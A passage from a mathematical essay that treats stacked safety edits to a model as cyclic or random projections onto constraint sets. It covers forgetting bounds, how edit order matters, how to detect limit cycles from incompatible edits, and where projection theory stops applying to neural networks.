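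Their construction keeps consecutive edits similar, so that the weights stay far from the solution. It also places most of the stack near the first edit and almost perpendicular to the last. We can imitate it by putting 909 near-copies of edit 1 before the rotating series. After all 1,000 edits, the average squared violation is about 0.93. A stack like this could plausibly arise from hundreds of variants of one early fix, followed by a slow drift in what the developer asks for.

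The problem remains with inequalities, even though they leave some slack. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* gives a similar construction with three weights, where each task is to classify one example with a margin. In simulations with more and more tasks, forgetting seems to come arbitrarily close to its maximum at some point in training, and the weights stay away from the feasible set.

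A second pass can help a lot. In the rotating series, reapplying edit 1 moves the weights from the perpendicular line straight to the crossing, where all 91 edits hold. This example is a lucky case, and in general the developer needs many passes.

### Bounds for a fixed cycle

For two edits applied alternately, Evron and colleagues find that the worst-case forgetting after $k$ steps is

$$\frac{1}{2e(k-1)} - \frac{1}{4e(k-1)^2} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{k^3}\right).$$

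After ten passes this is about 0.009, whatever the angle. The distance to the solution has no such uniform bound. In the worst case, its square is multiplied by $\cos^2\theta$ at each step, where $\theta$ is the smallest non-zero principal angle, and this factor approaches 1 as $\theta$ approaches 0.

For three or more edits in a fixed cycle, once the developer has made more than $T$ passes,

$$\frac{T^2}{24ek} \;\le\; \text{worst-case forgetting} \;\le\; T^2 \cdot \min\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}},\; \frac{d - r_{\max}}{2k}\right\}.$$

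Here $d$ is the number of weights and $r_{\max}$ the largest number of independent examples in any edit. Forgetting is at most 1, so the factor $T^2$ makes the bound $T^2/\sqrt{k}$ uninformative until $k$ exceeds $T^4$. For ten edits, that takes 1,000 passes. After 20 passes over the same ten edits, the lower bound is only about 0.008, which leaves a very wide gap between the lower and upper bounds on worst-case forgetting.

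The proof shows where the factors of $T$ come from. Suppose the developer has made $n$ passes, and let $\Delta_n$ be the drop in squared distance to $w^*$ that one more pass would bring. That pass would reach edit $m$'s constraint set after $m$ moves, so the weights can't be farther from the set now than the combined length of those moves. The square of a sum of $m$ lengths is at most $m$ times the sum of their squares. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of all the moves in the pass add up to $\Delta_n$. Edit $m$'s squared violation is therefore at most $m\Delta_n$. The last edit in the cycle holds exactly, and averaging over the whole stack gives

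$$\text{forgetting} \le \frac{T-1}{2}\,\Delta_n.$$

The last step is to bound $\Delta_n$. The drops over all passes add up to at most 1, so a typical drop after $n$ passes is about $1/n$, or $T/k$, and forgetting would then be of order $T^2/k$. But the pass that matters might bring an unusually large drop. Allowing for this weakens the bound to $\Delta_n \le 2\sqrt{T/n}$, which equals $2T/\sqrt{k}$ and leads to the $T^2/\sqrt{k}$ above. If the developer runs through the stack forwards and then backwards, this problem does not arise, and the worst case is exactly of order $T^2/k$.

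Kong and colleagues later proved a cyclic bound of order $T^3/k$, which does not depend on the number of weights. Yu and Diakonikolas obtained tight bounds for the cyclic Kaczmarz method in 2026, according to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*.

### Bounds for a random order

If the developer draws each edit at random from the stack, with repeats allowed, the factor $T^2$ goes away. Evron and colleagues bound the expected forgetting by

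$$\frac{9(d - r)}{k},$$

where $r$ is the average number of independent examples per edit. For a language model with billions of weights this looks useless. As in the feasibility formula, however, $d$ can be the number of independent directions among the edits' inputs. With ten such directions and one example per edit, the bound is $81/k$, whether the stack holds 20 edits or 2,000.

Stacks with thousands of independent directions need a bound that doesn't depend on $d$. In 2025, Evron and colleagues proved the first one, of order $1/k^{1/4}$, by treating each edit as one step of stochastic gradient descent. Attia and colleagues improved this to $1/\sqrt{k}$. In 2026, *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* improved it to $1/k^{3/4}$, and a few months later Dereziński and Dong proved $1/k$. No method can beat this rate in the worst case, because some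 edits may not have come up yet.

Two AI models, Gemini Deep Think and ChatGPT Pro, found the proof. Gemini connected the question to a branch of operator theory but cited references that did not establish its key inequality, which ChatGPT then proved by elementary means. By the Pythagorean theorem, the expected squared violation of a randomly drawn edit equals the expected drop in squared distance when the developer applies it. Since the draws are independent, deleting any one of $k+1$ random edits gives weights with the same distribution as after $k$ edits. The expected drop from the $k$th to the $(k+1)$th edit is therefore the expected increase in squared distance from deleting one edit, averaged over all $k+1$. The proof shows that these increases add up to at most a constant (3, for a starting distance of 1), so their average is at most $3/(k+1)$.

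In October 2026, *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* gave a simpler proof and explicit bounds on forgetting. Its definition of forgetting takes half the average squared distance to the constraint sets. If the weights start at distance $D$ from a common solution, expected forgetting after $k$ random edits is at most

$$\frac{10\,D^2}{k} \text{ for equalities,} \qquad \frac{129\,D^2\,\ln^2(ek)}{k} \text{ for any convex constraint sets.}$$

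With $D = 1$, the equality bound after 10,000 edits is 0.001. The comparable 2025 bound was 0.56, which is uninformative because forgetting on this scale can't exceed 0.5. The convex bound, which applies to most safety requirements, drops below 0.5 only after about 34,000 edits, so it gives no practical assurance for a stack of a few hundred, though it does establish how forgetting scales.

All these random-order bounds concern violation. The classic bound on distance is due to Strohmer and Vershynin, who in 2009 analysed the Kaczmarz method with randomly chosen equations. Stack the equations in a matrix $A$ and draw each row with probability proportional to its squared length. The expected squared distance then shrinks per step by at least the factor

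$$1 - \frac{1}{\tilde\kappa^2}, \qquad \tilde\kappa = \frac{\|A\|_F}{\sigma_{\min}(A)},$$

where $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and $\sigma_{\min}$ the smallest singular value. For two lines at 10 degrees, $\tilde\kappa^2$ is about 132, so the guaranteed reduction is under 1 percent per step. As the angle goes to 0, the guarantee vanishes.

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, explains why random choice is still attractive. The speed of the fixed-order method depends heavily on how the rows are arranged, and strongly correlated rows make it very slow. Random choice can greatly improve the guarantee. With only two edits, though, it is a disadvantage, because half the draws repeat the edit just applied and change nothing.

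### Applying each edit only partly

Before the unregularised $1/k$ bound, Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, had reached the same rate by holding each edit back. Their method adds a penalty for moving away from the previous weights, so that training minimises

$$\tfrac12\|Xw - y\|^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w - w_{t-1}\|^2.$$

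With a single example $x$, this removes only the fraction $\|x\|^2/(\|x\|^2 + \lambda)$ of the error. Stopping training after a set number of steps has a similar effect.

Let $R$ be the largest singular value of any edit's data matrix. With a fixed penalty of $\lambda = R^2(\ln k - 1)$, the expected average loss over the stack is at most $5D^2R^2\ln k/k$. With a penalty that grows over the sequence,

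$$\lambda_t = \frac{13R^2}{3}\cdot\frac{k+1}{k-t+2},$$

it is at most $20D^2R^2/(k+1)$. Both results assume random order and a common solution, and both bound violation, not distance.

The growing schedule works poorly for a safety stack. In a sequence of 1,000 edits, each with one example of length $R$, the first edit removes about 19 percent of its error and the last removes less than 0.05 percent. The newest fix, which is usually the reason for shipping an update, would therefore fail its own test. The theorem covers the average over a stack whose edits recur at random, where an edit that has little effect now has probably been applied before.

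Levinstein and colleagues left open whether the best rate requires regularisation. Dereziński and Dong later showed that it doesn't when the order is random. The bounds without regularisation also have smaller constants, with an average loss of at most $4.5D^2R^2/k$.

Holding back each edit with a penalty seems to reduce forgetting when the edits repeat in a fixed cycle. Cai and Diakonikolas proved an upper bound on forgetting of order $T\sqrt{\ln(k/T)}/k$ for a fixed penalty, set higher for larger stacks. Without a penalty, forgetting can be as large as $T^2/(24ek)$, so for large stacks the penalty reduces the worst case by nearly a factor of $T$.

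When the edits are inequalities, changing the penalty over time can prevent the weights from ever reaching a common solution, according to *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*. Levinstein and colleagues note that the paper's counterexample uses very weak penalties that increase at a doubly exponential rate, which is very different from the steady growth in their own schedule.

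### What is bounded, and how fast

Some bounds for inequality edits do cover distance. They depend on the complexity $c = \|w^*\|^2R^2$, where $w^*$ is the shortest weight vector that satisfies every edit with the required margin and $R$ is the length of the longest example. With ten edits and $c = 100$, the random-order bound takes 4,000 steps to fall by a factor of $e$, and the cyclic bound takes 160,000. The table lists the main results without constant factors or the scale of the starting distance.

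| Source | Order and edits | Bound after $k$ steps | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evron and colleagues, 2022 | two equality edits, alternating | $(\cos^2\theta)^{k-1}$ | squared distance |
| Evron and colleagues, 2022 | two equality edits, alternating | $1/k$ | violation |
| Evron and colleagues, 2022 | three or more, fixed cycle | $T^2/\sqrt{k}$ or $T^2(d-r_{\max})/k$ | violation |
| Evron and colleagues, 2022 | equalities, random | $(d-r)/k$ | violation |
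| *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, 2023 | inequalities, fixed cycle | $e^{-k/(16T^2c)}$ | distance and violation |
| *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, 2023 | inequalities, random | $e^{-k/(4Tc)}$ | distance and violation |
| Evron and colleagues, 2025 | convex sets, random | $1/k^{1/4}$ | violation |
| Levinstein and colleagues, 2025 | equalities, random, fixed penalty | $\ln k/k$ | violation |
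| Levinstein and colleagues, 2025 | equalities, random, growing penalty | $1/k$ | violation |
| Dereziński and Dong, 2026 | equalities, random | $1/k$ | violation |
| *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, 2026 | convex sets, random | $\ln^2 k/k$ | violation |

Every bound on the distance to the intersection of the constraint sets contains an angle, a condition number or a complexity, any of which can make convergence arbitrarily slow. Evron and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that bounds without such quantities are possible only for the distances to the individual sets.

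### Whether order changes the final weights

When equality edits are applied in a repeated cycle, their order affects how fast the weights converge but not which solution they reach. By Halperin's theorem, every fixed cyclic order converges to the common solution nearest to the starting weights. With inequality edits, the order can also affect which solution the weights reach.

Suppose two weights start at (1, 2). Edit E requires $w_2 \le 0$, and edit F requires $w_1 + w_2 \le 0$. If the developer applies E first, the weights move to (1, 0) and then to (0.5, −0.5). If the developer applies F first, they move to (−0.5, 0.5) and then to (−0.5, 0). Both final points satisfy both edits, so further passes change nothing. The two orders produce different models, and neither reaches (0, 0), the point nearest to the start that satisfies both edits.

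*Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* shows that, for its classification tasks, if the procedure starts from zero weights and reaches a common solution, that solution is at most twice as far from the start as the nearest common solution.

Dykstra's algorithm removes the dependence on order. It keeps a correction vector for each edit, initially zero. Before projecting onto an edit's constraint set, the developer adds that edit's correction to the weights. The new correction is the point before the projection minus the point after it. In effect, each pass undoes the edit's previous change to the weights and recomputes how much of it is still necessary.

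With E first, the first pass is the same as before and ends at (0.5, −0.5), with corrections of (0, 2) for E and (0.5, 0.5) for F. In the second pass, adding E's correction gives (0.5, 1.5), which projects to (0.5, 0) and reduces E's correction to (0, 1.5). Adding F's correction then gives (1, 0.5), which projects to (0.25, −0.25). The third pass ends at (0.125, −0.125). With F first, the passes end at (−0.5, 0), (−0.25, 0) and (−0.125, 0). Both sequences converge to (0, 0), the nearest feasible point.

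For closed convex sets with a common point, the algorithm always converges to the common point nearest to the start. It needs extra memory because each correction generally contains as many numbers as there are editable weights. The correction for a single linear inequality can be stored as one number, since it always points along the inequality's coefficient vector. The corrections don't help with equality edits, because they are perpendicular to the flat constraint set and the next projection onto that set removes them completely.

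### Random, cyclic and greedy orders

A developer who patches a live model applies fixes as faults turn up, but can choose the order when rebuilding the stack from the original model or reapplying old edits. That order can greatly affect the result. In the series of 91 rotating lines, applying the perpendicular line straight after edit 1 moves the weights to the crossing in one step. Shuffling the series also works well, because two lines drawn at random from it differ by about 30 degrees on average, and 90 projections at that angle would cut the distance to the crossing to about two millionths of its original size.

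In 2025, Evron and colleagues first proved that a single pass in random order is enough to prevent catastrophic forgetting in long sequences. They bound the expected forgetting after a shuffled pass over $T$ edits by a multiple of $1/T^{1/4}$. Attia and colleagues prove a stronger bound of $13/\sqrt{T}$. Forgetting is at most 1 on the scale used, so this bound is informative only for stacks of 170 edits or more.

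Random order can also beat a fixed cycle when the developer makes many passes. In a 2022 paper, Evron and colleagues tested a stack of 128 edits on two weights, designed to be as bad as possible for cyclic order. Random order caused less forgetting, averaged over five runs.

A greedy order picks the next edit based on the model's current state. Since each projection reduces the squared distance to the solution by the squared length of the move, it seems sensible to choose the edit that moves the weights farthest. Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, study this rule and one that needs less computation, which chooses the edit with the largest current error. Both tend to place dissimilar edits next to each other. Bell and Lawrence had earlier expected neural networks to do best when consecutive tasks were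 similar, but found that dissimilar neighbours often worked better.

Tsipory and colleagues compared the orders on 50 random regression tasks, each with ten independent examples in 100 dimensions. The greedy orders reduced the average loss faster than a random one. They then split the classes of CIFAR-100, a standard set of small labelled images, into 50 two-way classification tasks. They trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed, pretrained network, with a penalty for moving away from the previous weights. Greedy orders again beat a random one, this time on average test accuracy. The largest-error rule did as well as the largest-move rule, even when the researchers estimated the errors from 1 percent of the data, or five images per class. A developer with a test set for every edit should be able to use the same shortcut, since finding the worst-violated edit requires no training.

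The theory is less kind to greedy orders. It does favour them when each edit leaves only one direction in weight space free, as the lines in the plane do. A single greedy pass over $T$ such edits then has an average loss of at most $1/(eT)$. In general, however, a single greedy pass can fail badly. For any $d \ge 30$, Tsipory and colleagues construct $d - 1$ compatible edits on $d$ weights for which both greedy rules end with an average loss of at least

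$$\frac18 - \frac{1}{4d},$$

where 1 is the maximum. In their demonstration with 999 edits, the loss over the whole stack rises slowly as the pass goes on, and the model practically forgets everything it learns. Even with only three weights, they found stacks of up to 40 million edits on which the greedy loss stayed above a small positive level. A shuffled pass can't fail like this, because its expected loss must go to zero as the stack grows.

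Allowing edits to be repeated fixes the greedy order. If the developer can choose any edit at each step, including ones already applied, always choosing the one that causes the largest move keeps the loss after $k$ steps to at most order $1/k^{1/3}$. In a single pass, the large moves run out early, and the series of small moves that follows can undo old edits unnoticed. On random data, allowing repeats helped the greedy order and hurt the random order, though the classification experiments did not always follow this pattern.

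Tsipory and colleagues also propose a hybrid that starts greedily and switches to random order once the moves fall below a threshold. With a suitable threshold, the guarantee for shuffled passes also applies to the hybrid. In their experiments it did better than random order but worse than a purely greedy one. For a long stack applied once, it seems worth giving up some average speed to rule out a catastrophic order.

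Which edit comes last also matters. Two orders can end equally far from the common solution but differ in average violation, because a final edit that resembles many others also moves the weights close to their constraint sets. Li and Hiratani therefore suggest ordering tasks from least to most typical. For a safety stack, that would mean starting with unusual, narrow fixes and ending with broad refusal training, which overlaps with most of the other edits.

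## Recognising cycles when the edits are incompatible

When no weight setting satisfies every edit, repeated passes usually lead the weights into a limit cycle. If a developer keeps fixing the same few faults in turn, the weights may be in such a cycle.

### Two incompatible edits

Suppose a developer can adjust only one number, $x$, such as the strength of a steering vector that makes a model refuse. One edit requires $x \le 0$, so that the model answers permitted questions, and another requires $x \ge 1$, so that it refuses forbidden ones. Starting from $x = 3$, the first pass moves $x$ to 0 and then to 1, and every later pass repeats this, as with two parallel lines.

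Each move has length 1, the smallest distance between the two constraint sets. A cycle between two closed convex sets always consists of a pair of closest points, a result Censor and Zaknoon trace to a 1959 paper by Cheney and Goldstein. With two edits, the distance between these points therefore measures how badly the edits conflict. Here, loosening the two thresholds by a total of 1 would make them compatible.

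The weights reached this cycle within one pass, whereas two compatible edits at an angle keep getting closer to their common solution without reaching it. In *Infeasibility and Error Bound Imply Finite Convergence of Alternating Projections*, Behling, Bello-Cruz and Santos (2020) show that alternating projections reach a closest pair in finitely many steps whenever one set has flat faces, the other is a hyperplane and the two don't meet. Moving the sets farther apart tends to speed this up, and in one of their illustrations it cut the iterations from ten to five. Quick settling is therefore not evidence that two edits are compatible.

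### Three or more edits

The general theorem comes from Gubin, Polyak and Raik (1967), in *The method of projections for finding the common point of convex sets* (some databases spell the first name Gurin). Take $T$ constraint sets, each nonempty, closed and convex, at least one of them bounded, and project onto them in a fixed repeating order. Write $P_i$ for the projection onto edit $i$'s set. If the developer records the weights immediately after edit $i$ in every pass, those records converge to a point $\bar{x}_i$, and the points form a cycle:

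$$\bar{x}_2 = P_2\,\bar{x}_1,\quad \bar{x}_3 = P_3\,\bar{x}_2,\quad \dots,\quad \bar{x}_1 = P_1\,\bar{x}_T.$$

If the feasible set is empty, the points can't all be the same. Each edit's records settle, but the weights themselves keep moving.

An equality edit's constraint set is usually an unbounded flat, so the condition that one set be bounded may not hold. A developer can meet it by limiting the distance from the original weights and also projecting onto the set within that limit. The condition is stricter than necessary, since Censor and Tom showed in 2003 that it is enough for the records after one of the edits to stay bounded from a single starting point. Tanabe had already proved in 1971 that the Kaczmarz method converges to a limit cycle, as *Single Projection Kaczmarz Extended Algorithms* (2015) recounts.

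The simplest example with three edits uses two weights. The three constraint lines are the sides of an equilateral triangle with side 1, extended in both directions. Any two lines meet at a corner, so every pair of edits is compatible, but no point lies on all three lines.

Suppose the weights are on one side of the triangle, at distance $u$ from the corner that this side shares with the next edit's side. The two sides meet at 60 degrees, so the projection lands at distance $u/2$ from the same corner. The side has length 1, which puts the new point at distance

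$$u' = 1 - \frac{u}{2}$$

from the corner that it shares with the side after that. The value that repeats is $u = 2/3$. Any deviation from it halves and changes sign at every projection, so the weights approach the cycle rapidly from any starting point. On the cycle, each edit moves the weights by $\tfrac23 \sin 60° = 0.577$, and this continues for ever.

The three resting points form a smaller triangle inside the first. If the developer applies the edits in the reverse order, the same equation holds with the corners exchanged, and the weights settle into the mirror image of the first cycle. The order of compatible equality edits affects only the speed of convergence, but here it determines which three models the developer cycles through.

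The starting weights have less influence. *The difference vectors for convex sets* (Alwadani, Bauschke and colleagues, 2020) shows that three lines have exactly one cycle unless all three are parallel. Parallel lines have infinitely many, and the starting weights determine which one the edits reach. Even when a stack has many cycles, each edit makes the same move in all of them, and that move depends only on the constraint sets and their order.

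### Why a cycle can look like convergence

Suppose the weights start at the corner shared by sides 3 and 1, and the developer applies edits 1, 2 and 3 in that order. At the end of each pass the model looks like this:

| Pass | Change in weights since the previous pass | Violation of edit 1 | Violation of edit 2 | Violation of edit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.650 | 0.217 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.094 | 0.568 | 0.298 | 0 |
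| 3 | 0.012 | 0.578 | 0.288 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.577 | 0.289 | 0 |

The change between passes shrinks by a factor of eight each time, as it might if the weights were converging to a common solution, and the latest edit is fully satisfied. But the weights still travel about 1.73 within each pass, and the oldest edit ends up violated twice as much as the middle one, even though the three requirements are symmetrical.

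The same is true beyond the triangle. Bauschke proved in 2003 that the change over a complete pass tends to zero for any nonempty closed convex sets, even if they have no common point. If a training log compares only the checkpoints saved after each pass, the edits will therefore always seem to converge eventually.

Testing every edit at the end of a pass reveals violations but doesn't show whether the edits are incompatible, because compatible edits at a very small angle also leave a violation that barely changes. To tell the two cases apart, the developer can record how far each edit moves the weights. If a common solution lies within distance $D$ of the starting weights, the squared lengths of these moves add up to at most $D^2$. In the triangle, each pass adds about $3 \times 0.577^2 = 1$ to this sum. After five passes, the developer can rule out any common solution within distance 2,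 and after slightly more than 100 passes, any within distance 10.

This test works for any order of edits and doesn't require knowing the angles between them, but it assumes convex constraint sets and exact projections. It is also one-sided, because edits that meet at very small angles produce tiny moves, and a small sum can mean either slow convergence or a slight conflict. When the constraints are linear, a certificate of infeasibility proves directly that the edits are incompatible.

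In some stacks the weights never settle into a cycle. Alwadani and colleagues give an example with two weights and three requirements: $w_2 = 0$, $w_2 = 1$ and $w_2 \ge e^{w_1}$. The weights do cycle if the developer applies the requirements in that order, starting from a point with $w_1 \le 0$. They move from $w_2 = 0$ to $w_2 = 1$, where the third requirement already holds, and then back to $w_2 = 0$.

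If the first two edits are swapped, the third edit starts from height 0, below the curve $e^{w_1}$, and its projection moves the weights up and slightly to the left. The curve is lower there, so the next pass moves them left by less, but they never stop. Starting from $w_1 = 0$, they drift about 3.8 to the left in 1,000 passes, by which point each pass adds only about 0.0005. After a million passes the drift is about 7.3. It grows without bound, because the weights must go to infinity whenever a stack of convex sets has no cycle. *Compositions and convex combinations of asymptotically regular firmly nonexpansive mappings* (2011) credits this result to Bruck and Reich.

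Such slow drift would be easy to mistake for convergence. A cap on the total weight change rules out the drift, because one of the sets is then bounded and the 1967 theorem applies.

### A cycle is not a best compromise

With two edits, the cycle minimises the distance between a point in one set and a point in the other. If longer cycles also minimised some measure of total conflict, the developer could treat repeated passes as a way of finding a compromise, even without knowing its exact formula.

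The cycles are not always the shortest loops that touch every set. In the triangle example, the shortest loop that touches all three sides joins their midpoints and has length 1.5, while the cycle has length 1.73. Mathematicians had wondered since the 1960s whether the cycles minimise some other function. Baillon, Combettes and Cominetti (2011) proved in *There is no variational characterization of the cycles* that, with at least three sets and at least two weights, there is no function $\Phi(y_1, \dots, y_T)$ whose minimisers, with each $y_i$ restricted to edit $i$'s set, are exactly the cycles for every choice of nonempty closed convex sets.

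The proof is short. Take three edits applied in the order 1, 2, 3, and suppose that such a function $\Phi(y_1, y_2, y_3)$ exists.

1. Let edit 1's set contain only the origin and edit 3's set only a point $z$. Then $y_1 = 0$ and $y_3 = z$. The middle point $y_2$ is the projection of $y_1$ onto edit 2's set, so it is the point of that set nearest the origin. With $z$ fixed, the function $f_z(y) = \Phi(0, y, z)$ must therefore have its only minimum on any closed convex set at the point nearest the origin.

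2. It follows that $f_z$ is smaller at points closer to the origin. Take two points $p$ and $q$, with $p$ closer. Draw a fan of rays from the origin, at equal angles, between the direction of $q$ and the direction of $p$. Starting at $q$, project onto each ray in turn. Every step follows a straight segment whose endpoint is its nearest point to the origin, so $f_z$ falls at every step. With enough rays, the path spirals inwards so little that it reaches the direction of $p$ while still farther out than $p$. A last segment leads straight in to $p$, and $f_z$ falls again. Hence $f_z(p) < f_z(q)$.

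3. For almost every radius, $f_z$ is then constant on the circle of that radius around the origin. If it varied on some circle, its values would have to jump as the radius passed through that circle, since every value inside is lower and every value outside is higher. An increasing function can have only countably many jumps.

4. Now let $z$ have length 1, and choose a radius $\rho > 1$ at which both $f_z$ and $f_{-z}$ are constant. Let edit 3's set be the segment from $-z$ to $z$. If edit 2's set is the single point $\rho z$, the nearest point of the segment is $z$, and the only cycle is $(0, \rho z, z)$. If edit 2's set is $-\rho z$ instead, the only cycle is $(0, -\rho z, -z)$. Each cycle must have a lower value of $\Phi$ than the same triple with the other end of the segment, so

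$$\Phi(0, \rho z, z) < \Phi(0, \rho z, -z) = \Phi(0, -\rho z, -z) < \Phi(0, -\rho z, z) = \Phi(0, \rho z, z).$$

The two equalities hold because $\rho z$ and $-\rho z$ lie on the same circle. The chain implies that a number is smaller than itself, so $\Phi$ can't exist. The argument extends to more than three edits if the extra sets contain only the origin.

The argument works because each point in the cycle depends directly only on the point before it. For example, $y_2$ depends directly on $y_1$ but not on $y_3$, although $y_3$ depends on $y_2$. With two edits, each point is the projection of the other, so both minimise the same distance. *Fixed Point Strategies in Data Science* (2020) describes cycles as Nash equilibria, in which no player can do better by changing only their own move. Each point is as close to the previous point as its own constraint set allows, but nothing ensures that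 the points are good as a group.

The theorem rules out a single function that works for every stack. The cycle of one particular stack could still minimise some quantity or be a reasonable compromise, but a developer can't assume this. Even with a single weight, the cycle can be very poor. Suppose 99 edits require $x \le 0$ and one requires $x \ge 1$. If that one comes last, every pass ends at $x = 1$, which violates each of the other 99 requirements by 1, so the sum of squared violations is 99. At $x = 0.01$ the sum would be 0.99, a hundred times smaller.

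If any of the 99 comes last instead, the pass ends at $x = 0$ and the sum of squared violations is 1, which is almost the best possible. The result of a projection does not depend on how many edits agree, so the model that the developer ships depends heavily on which edit came last. The effect is milder in the triangle, where the sum is 0.42 at the end of a pass, compared with 0.25 at the centre, which is the least-squares compromise.

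Applying only part of each edit can bring the cycle closer to that compromise, but *A counterexample to De Pierro's conjecture* (2018) shows that, for general convex sets, making the steps ever smaller does not always lead to it.

### Random order on incompatible edits

If the developer draws the edits at random, the weight does not settle into a fixed loop. With the requirements $x \le 0$ and $x \ge 1$, it jumps between 0 and 1 according to which edit was drawn last. Hermer, Luke and Sturm (2022), in *Rates of Convergence for Chains of Expansive Markov Operators*, use almost the same example to show that the weight's probability distribution does settle. Once the developer has applied both edits, the weight is equally likely to be at 0 or 1 after any further draw. The mean of this distribution, 0.5, is the least-squares compromise.

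For linear equations, the weights hover in a region around the least-squares solution. Needell proved the first result of this kind in *Randomized Kaczmarz solver for noisy linear systems* (2009). The weights approach the region at the same rate as they would approach a common solution if there were one, and then get no closer. Bergou, Boucherouite and colleagues (2025), in *Where Have All the Kaczmarz Iterates Gone?*, sharpen the description. If the equations $Aw = b$ have a unique least-squares solution $w_{LS}$, and the developer draws the rows by Strohmer and Vershynin's rule, then after $k$ draws

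$$\mathbb{E}\,\|w_k - w_{LS}\|^2 \;\le\; \left(1 - \frac{\sigma_{\min}^2}{\|A\|_F^2}\right)^{k}\|w_0 - w_{LS}\|^2 \;+\; \frac{\|A w_{LS} - b\|^2}{\sigma_{\min}^2}.$$

The first term shrinks with every draw. The second doesn't depend on $k$, and its square root is the radius of the region, which equals the total error remaining at the best compromise divided by the smallest singular value of $A$. If the edits are compatible, the radius is zero and only the first term, Strohmer and Vershynin's bound, remains. Bergou and colleagues show that the region centred on the least-squares solution is the smallest of those their method yields.

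In the triangle, the remaining error at the centre is 0.5 and the smallest singular value is 1.22, so the radius is 0.408. The bound is exact for this stack in the long run, since the weights' root-mean-square distance from the centre tends to 0.408. The points of the fixed cycle are closer, all 0.333 from the centre. When the smallest singular value is tiny, the radius can be huge, though the weights may stay much closer to the centre.

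The radius describes an average, so individual models can lie outside it. If a series of draws happens to leave out edit 3, the weights move towards the corner where edits 1 and 2 both hold, 0.577 from the centre, and the violation of edit 3 rises towards 0.866. A developer who stops after a random draw could therefore ship a model that violates edit 3 by about 1.5 times the largest violation at any point of the fixed cycle.

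If the edits share a solution, the weights should approach it at a predictable rate. *Beyond Expectation* (2025) suggests that the system may have no solution if, after a given number of steps, the error is still far above the level that theory says it should almost certainly be below. Suppose three edits at the triangle's angles did share a solution, at distance 1 from the starting weights. After 20 random draws, the expected squared distance to that solution would be at most about one millionth. By Markov's inequality, the chance that any edit still had a violation of 0.5 would be under 4 in a million, so a violation that large would be strong evidence of a conflict.

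The check requires estimates of the smallest singular value and the distance to the supposed solution. If some edits are nearly parallel, the predicted convergence is so slow that a large error after thousands of draws does not show that the edits are incompatible.

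## How far projection theory describes a neural network

The convergence results for stacks of edits assume that every constraint set is convex and that each edit moves the weights exactly to the nearest point of its set. They also assume that the sets stay fixed while the developer applies other edits, and that the developer knows what each set contains. None of these four assumptions holds exactly for a deep network.

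### Constraint sets that are not convex

The smallest deep network multiplies its input by one weight, $w_1$, and the result by a second, $w_2$. If an edit requires an output of 1 for the input 1, its constraint set is the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$, which has two separate branches. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both lie on the curve, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), gives an output of 0, so the set isn't convex. Those two points are also tied as the nearest points on the curve to (0, 0), so the projection from (0, 0) isn't unique.

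Without convexity, repeated passes can cycle even when a common solution exists. *Quantitative convergence analysis of iterated expansive, set-valued mappings* (Luke, Thao and Tam, 2017) gives an example with a single weight. Edit G allows only the values 0 and 1, and edit H allows only 0 and 3/4, so a weight of 0 satisfies both. Suppose the developer applies H first. If the weight starts at 1, H moves it to 3/4, the nearest value H allows, and G then moves it back to 1, so the weight cycles forever. If the weight starts below 3/8, H moves it to 0, where it stays, so whether the developer sees a conflict depends on the starting weight.

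The test that sums the squared lengths of the moves also fails here. Each move has length 1/4, so the sum exceeds 1 after 17 moves. If the sets were convex, this would rule out any common solution within distance 1 of the start, but 0 is a common solution at distance exactly 1.

Isolated points are an extreme case, but the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$ can behave the same way. Suppose a second edit requires $w_1 + 10w_2 = -7$. The points (−5, −0.2) and (−2, −0.5), on the curve's negative branch, satisfy both edits. But weights that start at (3, 1/3), on the positive branch, settle into a loop between roughly (3.16, 0.32) and (3.03, −1.00) and never reach either point. Trying the edits again from a different starting point might solve the problem here, though it can't remove a conflict between convex sets.

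Luke and colleagues also show what survives. If the weights start close enough to a cycle or a common solution, they still approach it at a steady rate, provided that the sets are nearly convex in that region and don't run parallel to one another, along with some more technical conditions. In each pass through $T$ edits, the distance shrinks by at least the factor

$$c = \sqrt{1 + \varepsilon - \frac{1}{T\kappa^2}}.$$

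Here $\varepsilon$ measures the departure from convexity. Projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them farther apart, but projecting them onto a nonconvex set can, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest proportion by which a whole pass could increase their squared distance. The weights' distance from the cycle is at most $\kappa$ times the distance the next pass moves them.

The guarantee requires $\varepsilon < 1/(T\kappa^2)$, which becomes harder to meet as the stack grows. With $\kappa = 1$, ten edits can each contribute up to about 0.01 to $\varepsilon$, but a hundred edits can each contribute only about 0.0001. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the bound is loose even for convex sets. For the three lines that form an equilateral triangle, the bound gives a factor of 0.76 per pass, but the true factor is 0.125. A long stack might therefore converge even if it is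 well outside the range the theorem covers.

### Networks trained by projection alone

Projections can find useful weights in a real network despite the lack of convexity. *A Projection-Based Framework for Gradient-Free and Parallel Learning* (Bergmeister, Lal and colleagues, 2026) trains whole networks with projections instead of gradients. The method splits a network into elementary operations, such as a weighted sum, and treats every number passed between two operations as a separate variable. One constraint for each operation requires its output to match its inputs. Other constraints fix the training inputs, require the right answers and keep all copies of the same weight equal. Each projection then takes little computation. Any point that satisfies all the constraints gives weights that minimise the training loss.

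The researchers compared several projection methods with two gradient methods, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam. Cyclic projections correspond to applying edits in turn. The Douglas–Rachford method instead reflects the current point through one set and then the other, and moves halfway to the result. Test accuracy on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, was as follows:

| Network | Cyclic projections | Douglas–Rachford | SGD | Adam |
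|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 92.4% | 95.8% | 96.8% | 98.1% |
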